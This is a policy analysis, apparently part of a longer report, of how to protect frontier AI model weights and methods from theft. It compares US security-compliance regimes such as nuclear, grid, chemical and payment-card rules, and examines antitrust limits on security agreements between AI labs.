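A rival could also learn how a developer builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A developer eight months behind in its methods would therefore need roughly twice as much computing power to get the same result.

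The RAND study identifies 44 attack vectors for stealing a developer's methods, compared with 38 for stealing weights in the earlier study. Its experts thought that both spying through personal contact and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's staff management would be highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also accidentally reveal a method in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

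Methods are harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep a weight file on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them, but a useful method may fit in a few lines of code and may also be in documents, messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, which means each employee learns only what their own work requires.

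The study defines five levels of protection for methods, parallel to SL1 to SL5. The first two are largely ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The study predicts that these levels would hurt productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, because they would restrict so much of researchers' daily work.

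Weight security is still useful when methods leak, because anyone who learns a method still needs chips, data and time to train a model with it, which rules out most criminals. RAND also treats weight security as a precondition for protecting methods, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. But a state with plenty of computing power might value methods more than weights, because it could use the methods in every model it trained afterwards. If a standard covered only weights, such a state could steal methods instead.

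### Developers whom a national standard cannot bind

A US standard could not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that nobody can recall it afterwards. Thieves can also target foreign developers. Axios reports that Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. During that time, a thief would have had to get past Z.ai's security, which no American regulator could inspect.

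Foreign developers limit the benefit of binding domestic ones, but some benefit remains as long as the foreign developers are behind. If the best foreign model is three months behind, a thief may be able to get that level of capability whatever American law requires, but domestic security still determines whether the thief can get anything better. If foreign developers caught up, a thief could steal from them instead, and a US standard would mainly protect against people who could not reach foreign targets.

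*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a stronger objection to national rules. It argues that one country cannot contain open-weight models, and that restricting access to them drives users to foreign suppliers or informal channels that are harder to supervise. This objection applies more to a ban on publishing weights than to a security standard, which would still let customers use closed models and download open ones. The standard would drive customers away only if it made domestic models much more expensive or much slower to improve.

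### What a lead of several months is worth

UK AISI regards the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get models with similar abilities and no safeguards. A stolen copy of a closed model shortens that time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thief could take a model's weights one month after the developer finishes it, and that an open-weight equivalent appears after six months. The table shows when attackers would have the model before society's defences are ready.

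| Time defenders need | Exposure without theft | Exposure with theft | Effect of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | None | Months 1 to 4 | Three months of exposure |
| Nine months | Months 6 to 9 | Months 1 to 9 | Five more months of exposure |
| No defence possible | From month 6 | From month 1 | Exposure begins five months earlier |

Weight security is most clearly worthwhile in the first case, because it prevents the exposure altogether. It is hardest to defend in the last case, where a group that could not steal the model might carry out the same attack five months later with an open-weight model. The delay could still help if police caught the group first, or if the open-weight developer removed the dangerous knowledge before releasing its model. A theft after month six would make no difference in any of the three cases.

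A rival developer that is three months behind and steals the leader's newest model gets a capability it would otherwise have reached in three months. If the copy does not speed up the rival's research, the benefit ends when its own models catch up. But if the copy makes that research 50% faster, the rival does four and a half months' work in those three months and permanently narrows the gap by a month and a half.

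A security mandate can shorten the lead it is supposed to protect. If it slowed the leading developers by 5%, they would lose about 18 days of progress a year. Suppose a theft would wipe out a 93-day lead completely. If protecting that lead were the only goal, the mandate would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft by about 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a slowdown of 1%, a reduction of 4 points would be enough. This calculation leaves out the main reason for a mandate, which is to prevent harm from criminals and other attackers.

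### Models for which theft still matters most

Unreleased models have the fewest substitutes. Raschka's comparison starts from a closed model's release, but the developer may have had the same capability for some time before that. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release. Someone who steals the model as soon as it is finished has it eight months before the equivalent appears, twice the measured gap. The theft would also come before most defenders could use the model to prepare. Anthropic's Model 2, which had no customers, was a model of this kind.

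Theft also matters more when a model makes a sudden advance. UK AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21% on a test of building attacks against the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, although the two models were almost level on high-school competition mathematics. Amazon's results suggest that open-weight models are also still poor substitutes on very long tasks. A model that could automate AI research would be especially valuable for a rival to steal, because the theft could permanently narrow the gap.

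Once anyone can download an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities as a closed one, guarding the closed model's weights achieves little, so a binding standard could then relax its requirements. Google DeepMind's policy already has an exception for models with publicly available equivalents, although the company decides when the exception applies. A regulator would have to test the open model for the particular ability that made the closed one dangerous, because Kimi K3's results show that a model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind in hacking.

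## How common security standards worked in other industries

The closest evidence on how a binding weight security standard would work comes from industries that already have common security rules. Nuclear plants, chemical factories, hospitals and shops all hold things that a thief or saboteur could use to harm other people. In each case, a government or an industry body concluded that companies would not protect these things well enough on their own. The experience of these industries bears on premise 4 of the argument for a mandate, that voluntary agreement is not enough, and premise 5, that a mandate's gains exceed its costs.

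### Seven American regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US compliance regimes, which are systems that set security rules for private organisations and check whether those organisations follow them. The researchers chose regimes that differ in who leads them, what they protect and whether organisations can opt out. They also conducted 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed academic, government and industry literature.

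| Regime | What it protects | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act and nuclear regulation | Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | Dangerous chemicals | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), until 2023 |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The electricity grid | An industry body and a federal regulator |
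| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) | Payment card data | An industry council |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Patients' health information | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Industrial Security Program (NISP) | Classified information held by contractors | A Defense Department agency |
| Defense acquisition rules (DFARS clause 252.204-7012) | Other sensitive defence information held by contractors | Department of Defense |

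They also draw lessons from an eighth, FedRAMP, under which the federal government approves cloud services for its agencies.

The grid and the card system adopted common rules because one careless company could cause trouble for the rest. The nuclear and chemical rules aim to prevent disasters that would mainly hurt the public. The other rules protect patients' or the government's information. The case for an AI standard combines the first two concerns, trouble for other companies and the danger of a disaster.

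Mitch and colleagues conclude that an effective regime has four elements:

- leadership with enough legal authority, staff and expertise
- clear requirements for what organisations must protect and how
- verification, for example through audits or incident reports
- enforcement, for example through fines, loss of a licence or bad publicity

They found lower compliance and more security gaps where one of these was weak. For example, FedRAMP could not approve cloud services fast enough, and some agencies used unapproved ones instead.

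The researchers do not present the regimes as best practice, because some of their features may reflect political trade-offs. They looked mainly at American rules and spoke to few current employees of AI companies. Some federal experts were reluctant to give interviews during the change of administration in early 2025. The most serious limitation is that there is little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are, so the researchers could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security. Most of their evidence shows only whether organisations followed the rules.

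### Nuclear plants and the defined attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to be able to stop a specified kind of attacker, which it calls the design basis threat. This protection target is the closest existing equivalent to one of RAND's security levels.

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to prepare for stronger attackers, and in 2005 Congress told it to revise its general rule. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires plants to defend against attackers who are willing to die, have help from an insider and arrive in several groups through several entrances. The attackers may come by land or water and also use cyberattacks.

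The public rule describes the attacker only in general terms. Details such as specific weapons are in documents that the NRC shows only to people with clearance and a need to know. It can update these documents as threats change, within the scope of the rule. Critics complained that this amounted to making rules in secret. An AI regulator would face the same choice. Publishing the exact attacks that developers must withstand would help thieves, but hiding them would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the standard was strict enough.

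The NRC required nuclear plants to defend against the largest attack that a private security force can reasonably be expected to repel. Guards cannot legally use the most powerful military weapons. A 1967 rule, written when officials feared that Cuba might attack plants in Florida, also excuses plants from defending against "enemies of the state". Some commenters on the 2007 rule wanted a clear line between the plants' responsibilities and the government's, but the NRC thought a fixed line was neither possible nor desirable.

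All comparable plants, old or new, face the same threat, but each writes its own security plan for the NRC to approve. Research reactors are exempt because the NRC considers them a lower risk. The NRC also excused one power plant from some anti-theft rules for test fuel containing plutonium, because each fuel assembly weighed about 1,500 pounds and a thief would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could require less protection for model weights that would be of little use to a thief.

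The NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. It can consider cost only when choosing among ways to meet that standard. A similar AI law would settle part of premise 5 in advance, because legislators would have decided that adequate protection is worth the cost.

Since 2005, federal law has required a mock attack at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. Inspectors look for weak points in the plant's defences and design attacks to exploit them, with help from members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force then tries to reach key safety equipment and simulate destroying it, while the plant's guards try to stop it.

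The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results of 33 exercises with simulated attacks in 2025, including at a nuclear fuel facility. The guards defended effectively in 30. One result was marginal, meaning the attackers simulated destroying some of the key equipment but not a complete set. The other two defences were ineffective. Since 2018, between zero and two exercises a year have found the defence ineffective.

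Of all the evidence from these regimes, the mock attacks come closest to measuring security, because they test a plant's defences in action, though only against the attacker the NRC has defined. The NRC classed every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of very low security significance, so a plant can fail a mock attack without facing a serious penalty. For worse problems, the NRC can fine a plant, suspend its licence or order it to shut down.

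The plants' digital security looks weaker. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 problems that inspectors found in 2025. They completed 26 cybersecurity reviews and 259 reviews of other kinds, so they found about 20 times as many problems per cybersecurity review. The current cybersecurity inspections began only in 2022, and the NRC expects findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. This part of the nuclear record is still the most relevant to AI, because model weights are digital.

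Counts of findings can also make security look better than it is. The 2025 total for power plants and fuel facilities was 48% lower than in 2024, although the NRC carried out only 10% fewer inspections. The NRC attributes the drop largely to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a change in June 2025, when it began checking only the minimum number of items its procedures require unless a plant performed badly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from less thorough inspections. The NRC plans to stop running mock attacks itself after 2028 and instead observe a single exercise run by each plant.

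### The electricity grid and the end of voluntary rules

In 1965, a power failure left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). As Mitch and colleagues recount, some companies did not fully follow NERC's standards, and NERC had no legal power to enforce them. It asked Congress for that power and received it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

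The current security rules consist of ten standards for companies that generate, transmit or distribute bulk power. NERC develops the standards, and they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them.

This history supports premise 4 more strongly than that of any other regime. Electricity companies had good reasons to cooperate, since they depended on one another every day, and they had decades to make voluntary rules work, but the body in charge still decided it needed legal powers.

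It is less clear how much the mandate improved security. A 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the grid's rules did not fully cover recommended cybersecurity practices. Mitch and colleagues cite this as evidence that rules written by an industry may be less strict than those written by a government.

The grid also differs from AI in that one power company's failure can spread to the others, as in the models of contagion. A theft from one AI developer does not shut down its rivals, and may even help them if it damages a competitor. AI developers therefore have less reason than power companies to police one another, and are less likely to ask for a mandate as NERC did.

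### Payment cards and rules set by industry

Widespread fraud led the payment card industry to write its own security standard. It has 12 requirements and applies to merchants, banks and payment processors. These companies all handle the same kind of data in similar ways, so the rules can be quite detailed, for example on how to control network access and trace where card data goes. A company that cannot follow a rule as written may use another measure if it can show that it meets the same objective.

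Companies check their compliance partly with automated scans that look for known weaknesses in their networks. Independent researchers tested the scanning tools and found that some did not consistently detect known weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues report that, as a result, some companies received certificates despite serious security problems.

Mitch and colleagues describe the card industry as enforcing its own rules, but later write that enforcement in both the card and electricity industries depends on government-authorised powers. The later description fits NERC after 2005 better than payment cards. A merchant that breaks the card industry's rules may lose the ability to accept cards, and few shops can afford that. AI developers face no obvious equivalent penalty. The companies that rent out computing power could perhaps refuse to serve a careless developer, but some of the largest, such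 as Google and Amazon, are developers themselves.

Banks and card companies also had a direct financial reason to act, because they lose money to fraud. But much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people not represented in a consortium of AI developers. If the consortium based its standard only on its members' losses, it would choose too little protection, for the same reason a single lab does.

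### Chemical plants and the end of a mandate

The chemical rules began in 2007 as a precaution against terrorists stealing dangerous chemicals or sabotaging plants. In 2025, 89 million people lived or worked near an American facility with high-risk chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*.

CISA's chemical security rules bound only a small part of the industry. Murray (2023), who was in charge of chemical security at CISA, writes in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the agency screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed 3,200 of them, about 8%, as high-risk. Facilities moved in and out of the programme as they acquired or got rid of dangerous chemicals. A high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering matters such as its perimeter, staff vetting and incident response. CISA approved and inspected the plan but did not dictate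 specific measures, so a factory might build a fence while a university might control access to a single laboratory building.

CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month and found security gaps in more than a third of them. This suggests that many facilities still did not fully meet the standard years into the programme. The inspections also seem to have been useful, because facilities then had to add the missing measures to their plans.

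In July 2023, Congress let the legal authority for CFATS, the federal chemical security programme, expire. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes Senator Rand Paul's objections that the rules burdened businesses, kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated other regulations. GAO had found in 2021 that six of eight other federal programmes had some overlapping requirements, and that exemptions from the chemical rules might leave some facilities without enough oversight.

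Much of the industry wanted to keep the mandate. Bulk Transporter, a trade publication, reported that two chemical industry groups urged Congress to renew it. Companies that have already paid for security may want their competitors to pay too, which is how advocates expect careful AI developers to behave. But the industry's support is also consistent with Paul's objection, which implies that established companies may favor rules because they keep out new competitors.

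After the lapse, facilities no longer had to follow their security plans, and CISA could no longer inspect them or check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Four months later, Murray, an official who was campaigning to restore the programme, estimated that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed. The estimate is still reasonable, because at the earlier rate CISA would have made about 640 inspections in that time and found gaps in more than 210 of them.

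When the mandate lapsed, the inspections ended too, so the government lost its main way of finding out whether security had declined. That made it harder to judge what the mandate had achieved by comparing the same facilities with and without it. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring some measurements to continue even if the security requirements expired.

### Whether mandates improve security

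There is stronger evidence that organisations neglect rules nobody checks than that mandates prevent breaches. In the early years of the health information rules, the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit found that some did not use multifactor authentication and managed known weaknesses badly. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before winning contracts.

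This evidence casts doubt on self-certification for the lowest tier of SAFE-AI, the mandate that Mitch and colleagues outlined. Self-certification may be acceptable for weak models that few thieves want, but it failed in both health care and defence.

Companies that comply can also be breached even when the regulator does check. The grid's rules left out some recommended practices, so a company could follow every rule and still have a known kind of weakness. In the card industry, faulty scanning tools let companies pass with problems that the rules were supposed to catch. An organisation may pass an inspection and then let its security slip, or meet each written requirement without thinking about how an attacker would get in. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can encourage this last habit.

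It is hard to judge a mandate by the number of breaches, as health care shows. Breaches rose sharply while the health information rules were in force. Over the same period, the number of federal investigators fell by 30%, at one point to only 60, although the rules cover more than a million organisations. Medical records were also moving onto computers, which gave thieves more to steal, and the rules require organisations to report breaches. The rise could therefore mean that the rules failed, that the government did not enforce them, or that breaches would have risen even more without them.

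The Department of Homeland Security, which oversaw the chemical programme, reported that facilities increased their security measures by almost 60% under it. If that figure is right, it is good evidence that rules backed by inspections change what companies do. It does not show how many of the measures companies would have adopted anyway, or whether the measures stopped any attacks. Successful attacks on chemical or nuclear plants are so rare that even an effective programme might never visibly reduce their number. The same would be true of a programme to prevent weight theft.

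### What carries over to AI

The small number of frontier developers makes a mandate easier to enforce. At 160 inspections a month, CISA could visit each of the 3,200 high-risk chemical facilities about once every 20 months. A federal health investigator, by contrast, could be responsible for more than 16,000 organisations. Only 94 US nuclear reactors were operating in early 2025, and NRC (2025) placed 85 of them in its highest category for safety and security. Only about a dozen AI companies have published frontier safety policies. A regulator with enough skilled staff could test each of them every year, more often than the NRC stages mock attacks at nuclear plants. It would also have to test the cloud providers that hold copies of the weights.

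Model weights are more like medical records or card numbers than nuclear fuel, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. When nuclear material is stolen, inspectors can find the loss by weighing and counting what is left. The regimes that protect information are therefore a better guide to weight theft, and their record is worse than that of the nuclear plants. This is partly because they check very large numbers of organisations weakly, which an AI regulator could avoid. The regulator would still face the difficulty of securing computers, which the nuclear plants' own cybersecurity findings suggest is another cause.

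AI models also change faster than most of these assets. The chemical plant rules are a partial precedent because they applied to a facility based on what it held at the time. Murray estimated that at least 200 new facilities acquired dangerous chemicals in the four months after the lapse, so CISA had to keep its list up to date. But a chemical's dangers are well known before a factory buys it, while a developer may learn what a new model can do only after training it. Regulators may also struggle to revise the security measures as quickly as the models improve.

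The comparison is hardest to apply to state-backed attackers. If legislators followed the NRC's reasoning, they would require developers to stop only the attackers that a private company can reasonably be expected to stop. That might mean SL3, or SL4 once the technology allows it, with the government responsible for stopping stronger attackers. But a foreign army would have to get past American forces to reach a nuclear plant in Florida, whereas foreign hackers can attack a company's servers directly. To help stop these hackers, the government would have to work inside or alongside the companies, for example by passing on intelligence, vetting staff and testing defences.

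The rules for classified information may be a closer precedent, since contractors hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want. Contractors must follow detailed procedures, and individuals who deliberately mishandle the information can go to prison. However, contractors choose this work and the government pays them for it, and a company that finds the rules too burdensome can stop doing the work. A general mandate for AI would bind developers that had not chosen to do government work.

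Foreign competition makes the comparison even less favourable. A company that uses an American AI model can switch to a Chinese open-weight model within days, while a household cannot easily switch to a power plant on another continent if security rules raise the price of electricity. An AI mandate could therefore drive customers to developers outside its reach, a problem that nuclear and electricity regulators seldom face.

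### Four options and their ratings

Mitch and colleagues used the seven regimes to design four approaches for AI. SAFE-AI, the government mandate, resembles the nuclear and chemical rules most closely.

The second approach, SecureAI, would use the government's buying power. Federal agencies could use AI systems only from developers that met a security standard, and FedRAMP would manage the approvals with help from independent assessors. The required level would depend on which government data the system handled. Personnel records would require a level between SL1 and SL3, law enforcement data SL4, and secret intelligence SL5.

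These tiers are unsuited to preventing dangerous thefts because they reflect the sensitivity of the data a model handles, not the danger of the model. A model that could replace a scarce weapons expert would need only the lowest tier if agencies used it for personnel records. The top tier also demands security that RAND judged unattainable in 2024, so if officials applied it strictly, agencies might be unable to use any AI system for their most secret work.

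Under the third approach, developers would form a consortium called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its rules. Its committees would set the standard, accredit outside auditors and settle disputes. A member that failed to fix a problem could lose its certificate, and the consortium could publish the failure. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could provide a starting point, although antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to.

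The fourth approach keeps self-regulation but adds government help. Officials would share intelligence about attackers, work with companies on technical standards, and give them access to government penetration testers and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues rate the four options as follows. They score each one on how well it minimises the burden on industry, and the table reverses those scores so that "high" means a heavy burden.

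| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
| Condition of federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements based mainly on who would have to take part and how strongly the rules could be enforced. The study also rates the industry certificate inconsistently, as a light burden in this comparison but a moderate one elsewhere.

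The high ratings for a mandate also depend on the government running it well. Health information security is mandated too, but for years regulators checked too little and many organisations ignored basic requirements. The chemical rules had regular inspections and wide support, and Congress still let them expire. A fair comparison would assume that a mandate faces ordinary budget limits and political opposition, and that a consortium's members have ordinary disagreements. The mandate would probably still achieve more, though perhaps by less than the ratings suggest, because the grid's voluntary system failed to get every company to comply.

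Mitch and colleagues also give an argument for the consortium. Developers know their own systems, so they may be able to identify measures that are cheaper and provide more protection than a regulator's list. This argument is more convincing for the technical content of a standard than for the choice of how strong an attacker it should defend against. Developers would pay for protection against a stronger attacker, while the public would receive much of the benefit.

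Legislators could use these approaches in sequence. Developers could first write a standard and train auditors through a consortium, and Congress could later make the standard binding, as it did for the grid. But Congress might wait too long, because a state that stole model weights would try to hide the theft, whereas blackouts made the grid's weaknesses obvious.

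## Antitrust law and security agreements between competitors

Frontier developers could write a common security standard without waiting for Congress, but antitrust law limits what they may agree to do because they are competitors. If fear of lawsuits keeps them from cooperating, that strengthens the claim that voluntary agreement does not fix the shortfall in security (premise 4 of the argument for a mandate). Their legal risk depends on what the agreement requires.

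### The Sherman Act and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban almost any business contract, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main tests they apply.

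Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or per se. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a court presumes harm and generally won't consider evidence that the agreement did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by improving the product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have done the same. Plaintiffs usually lose rule of reason cases, where proving harm takes expensive evidence about a whole market.

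Both tests require an agreement, so a lab that decides by itself to hold back a model until its security improves does not violate section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour by competitors cannot support a claim unless something suggests that they agreed to it. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if they signed nothing.

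The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue over an unlawful agreement between competitors. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss and can demand the whole sum from any one member of the agreement. If the agreement cost customers $200 million, a single lab could owe $600 million.

### Public safety as a defence

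The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the general policy, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

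This is a problem for the economic argument for a security standard, which depends on the harm theft does to outsiders. Most of those outsiders don't buy AI models, so a court may give their safety little or no weight. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from offsetting competitive harm with safety benefits at all.

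Labs would do better to defend a standard by showing how it helps their customers. A bank that has trained a lab's model on its own records has reason to care whether thieves can copy that model, but it cannot inspect the lab's defences. Certification under the standard would help the bank compare labs, and so help labs compete on security.

The engineers' case does not rule out such arguments, because the Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe builds on this in *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*, where he suggests that a ban on unsafe AI engineering might escape the per se rule if a professional body issued it, it did not directly affect price or output, and it corrected a market failure such as customers' inability to judge quality. He presents this only as a plausible argument and does not predict that such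 a rule would survive in court.

### Three hypothetical agreements

Suppose labs A, B and C supply most of the frontier models sold in the United States and want to cooperate on weight security. They could share data about attacks, promise to meet a common standard, or promise to delay any model that fails it.

| Agreement | Freedom each lab gives up | Likely test | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
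| Share threat data | None | Rule of reason, or a statutory exemption | Lowest |
| Adopt a common standard | Choosing weaker security | Rule of reason | Moderate, depending on how the labs write and enforce it |
| Delay any model that fails | Choosing when to sell a product | Possibly per se | Highest |

### Sharing threat data

If Lab A detects an attempt to access its model weights, it can send Labs B and C the attacker's IP addresses, a sample of the malware and a description of the method. Each lab still decides for itself how to use the information and sets its own prices and release dates, so sharing it does not reduce competition.

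In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The Justice Department had already cleared a similar exchange in the electricity industry in 2000.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. As Felstead explains, private organisations do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or by helping one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The Act does not protect price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists and future business plans. Lab A could therefore tell Lab B how an intruder got in, but should not share the release date of the model the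 intruder targeted.

The exemption also fits some of RAND's attack vectors better than others. A warning about malicious software clearly concerns a cyber threat, but a warning that a suspected spy is applying to one lab after another may not. If the labs agreed not to hire that person, they would be limiting competition for staff.

The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it with a stopgap that ran to 30 January 2026. The exemption therefore covers an exchange only if an extension is in force at the time. Without one, the exchange is probably still lawful under the reasoning of the 2014 statement, but the labs lose the certainty of a statute.

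Developers already do some of this. Felstead notes that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing arrangement in March 2025, although few details are public. Legal risk has evidently not prevented this kind of cooperation.

### Adopting a common standard

Now suppose the three labs agree to reach SL3. Their customers might complain that the agreement raises prices. Lab D, a smaller rival, might complain that buyers now demand a certificate it cannot afford. A court would normally apply the rule of reason and ask whether the standard improves the product enough to justify these effects, and whether the labs could have achieved the same improvement with a less restrictive agreement.

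The antitrust risk would depend largely on how the labs wrote the standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire-safety association was deciding whether its electrical code, which many state and local governments routinely turned into law, should allow plastic pipes for wires. The largest maker of steel pipes and its allies recruited new members to vote against plastic at the association's annual meeting, and the proposal narrowly failed. The Supreme Court upheld the steel maker's liability. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but only if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the result.

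Companies can also abuse a standard after it is finished. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the society's boiler code covered a safety device that shuts off the fuel when the water runs low. An executive at the dominant manufacturer of these devices was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He and the chairman arranged an official letter implying that a competitor's new device was unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff showed it to customers. The Court held the society liable, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor benefited from it.

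An AI security standard could be misused in similar ways. Google and Amazon both develop models and rent out computing power. If a control list named hardware that only one of them supplied, it could shut out rivals that had equally good protection. A protection target would be harder to misuse because it lets developers choose how to meet it, but someone would still have to interpret it. If an employee of lab A sat on the panel that decided whether lab D's security could stop a crime syndicate, D could make the same complaint as the maker of the boiler device.

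The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as amended in 2004, gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge a standards development organisation's work on standards by the rule of reason. If the organisation notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, it can also limit its liability to the actual loss, which would cut the $600 million in the earlier example to $200 million. To qualify, it has to follow open and balanced procedures and allow appeals.

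This protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part, so a lab whose staff helped rig the standard would still owe triple damages. The same law protects research joint ventures, including companies that test products together, but Felstead points out that this part excludes agreements restricting how members market or provide their products.

Enforcing a standard raises the antitrust risk further. A consortium can withdraw a certificate or publish a failure at relatively low risk if its procedure is fair, but labs would take a greater risk by persuading cloud providers to refuse service to any developer without a certificate. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies refused to supply fuel for burners without an industry association's seal of approval, and that the association's tests were not objective. The Supreme Court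 allowed the claim to proceed as a per se violation. Courts have since become more tolerant of exclusion with a plausible business reason, but a boycott is still among the riskiest ways to enforce a standard.

To be lawful, the standard must also leave each lab free to exceed it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing not to install them before a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. If A, B and C agreed not to go beyond SL3, they would be suppressing competition in security.

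### Delaying models that fail

In the last agreement, A, B and C promise not to release a model until an auditor confirms that its weights have the required protection. This is a strong penalty for missing the standard, since a delayed lab can lose its lead. The agreement also looks like a restriction on output, because competitors have agreed in advance on a condition under which one of them will stop selling.

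Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a related scheme in which developers pause work when tests find dangerous capabilities. They consider four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure but with no agreement, the risk is small.
- If developers sign a contract to pause, it might be illegal per se.
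- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails, the arrangement may still work like a joint restriction on output.
- If a law requires the pause, compliance does not violate antitrust law.

The hypothetical delay agreement restricts less than a coordinated pause, because if B fails the audit, A and C can carry on. The labs could argue that the delay merely enforces a reasonable product standard, and an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen that argument. Felstead thinks such an auditor could also support an argument for the rule of reason, by analogy with products that could not exist without cooperation. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) because sports teams need common rules to play one another. The comparison is weak, since labs already sell models without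 agreeing on common rules.

Professional Engineers also applies most strongly to this agreement. If the labs defended it by saying that competition would otherwise push them to release models before securing them, they would come close to the defence the Court rejected. Each lab would take less legal risk by announcing its own release rule. But plaintiffs would have a stronger case if that rule depended on what rivals do, as two of Anthropic's commitments do, because they could present matching announcements as an offer and an acceptance.

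### The same agreements in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement can escape the ban if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. European courts have also upheld some professional rules that serve a public interest, as in the *Wouters* case on Dutch lawyers (2002), but not rules whose object is to restrict competition.

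The European Commission's 2023 guidelines include a safe harbour for standard-setting. It applies if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair, and compliance is optional. A private standard that bound its members would not meet the last condition. It could still be lawful, but the members would have to show that its effects were acceptable.

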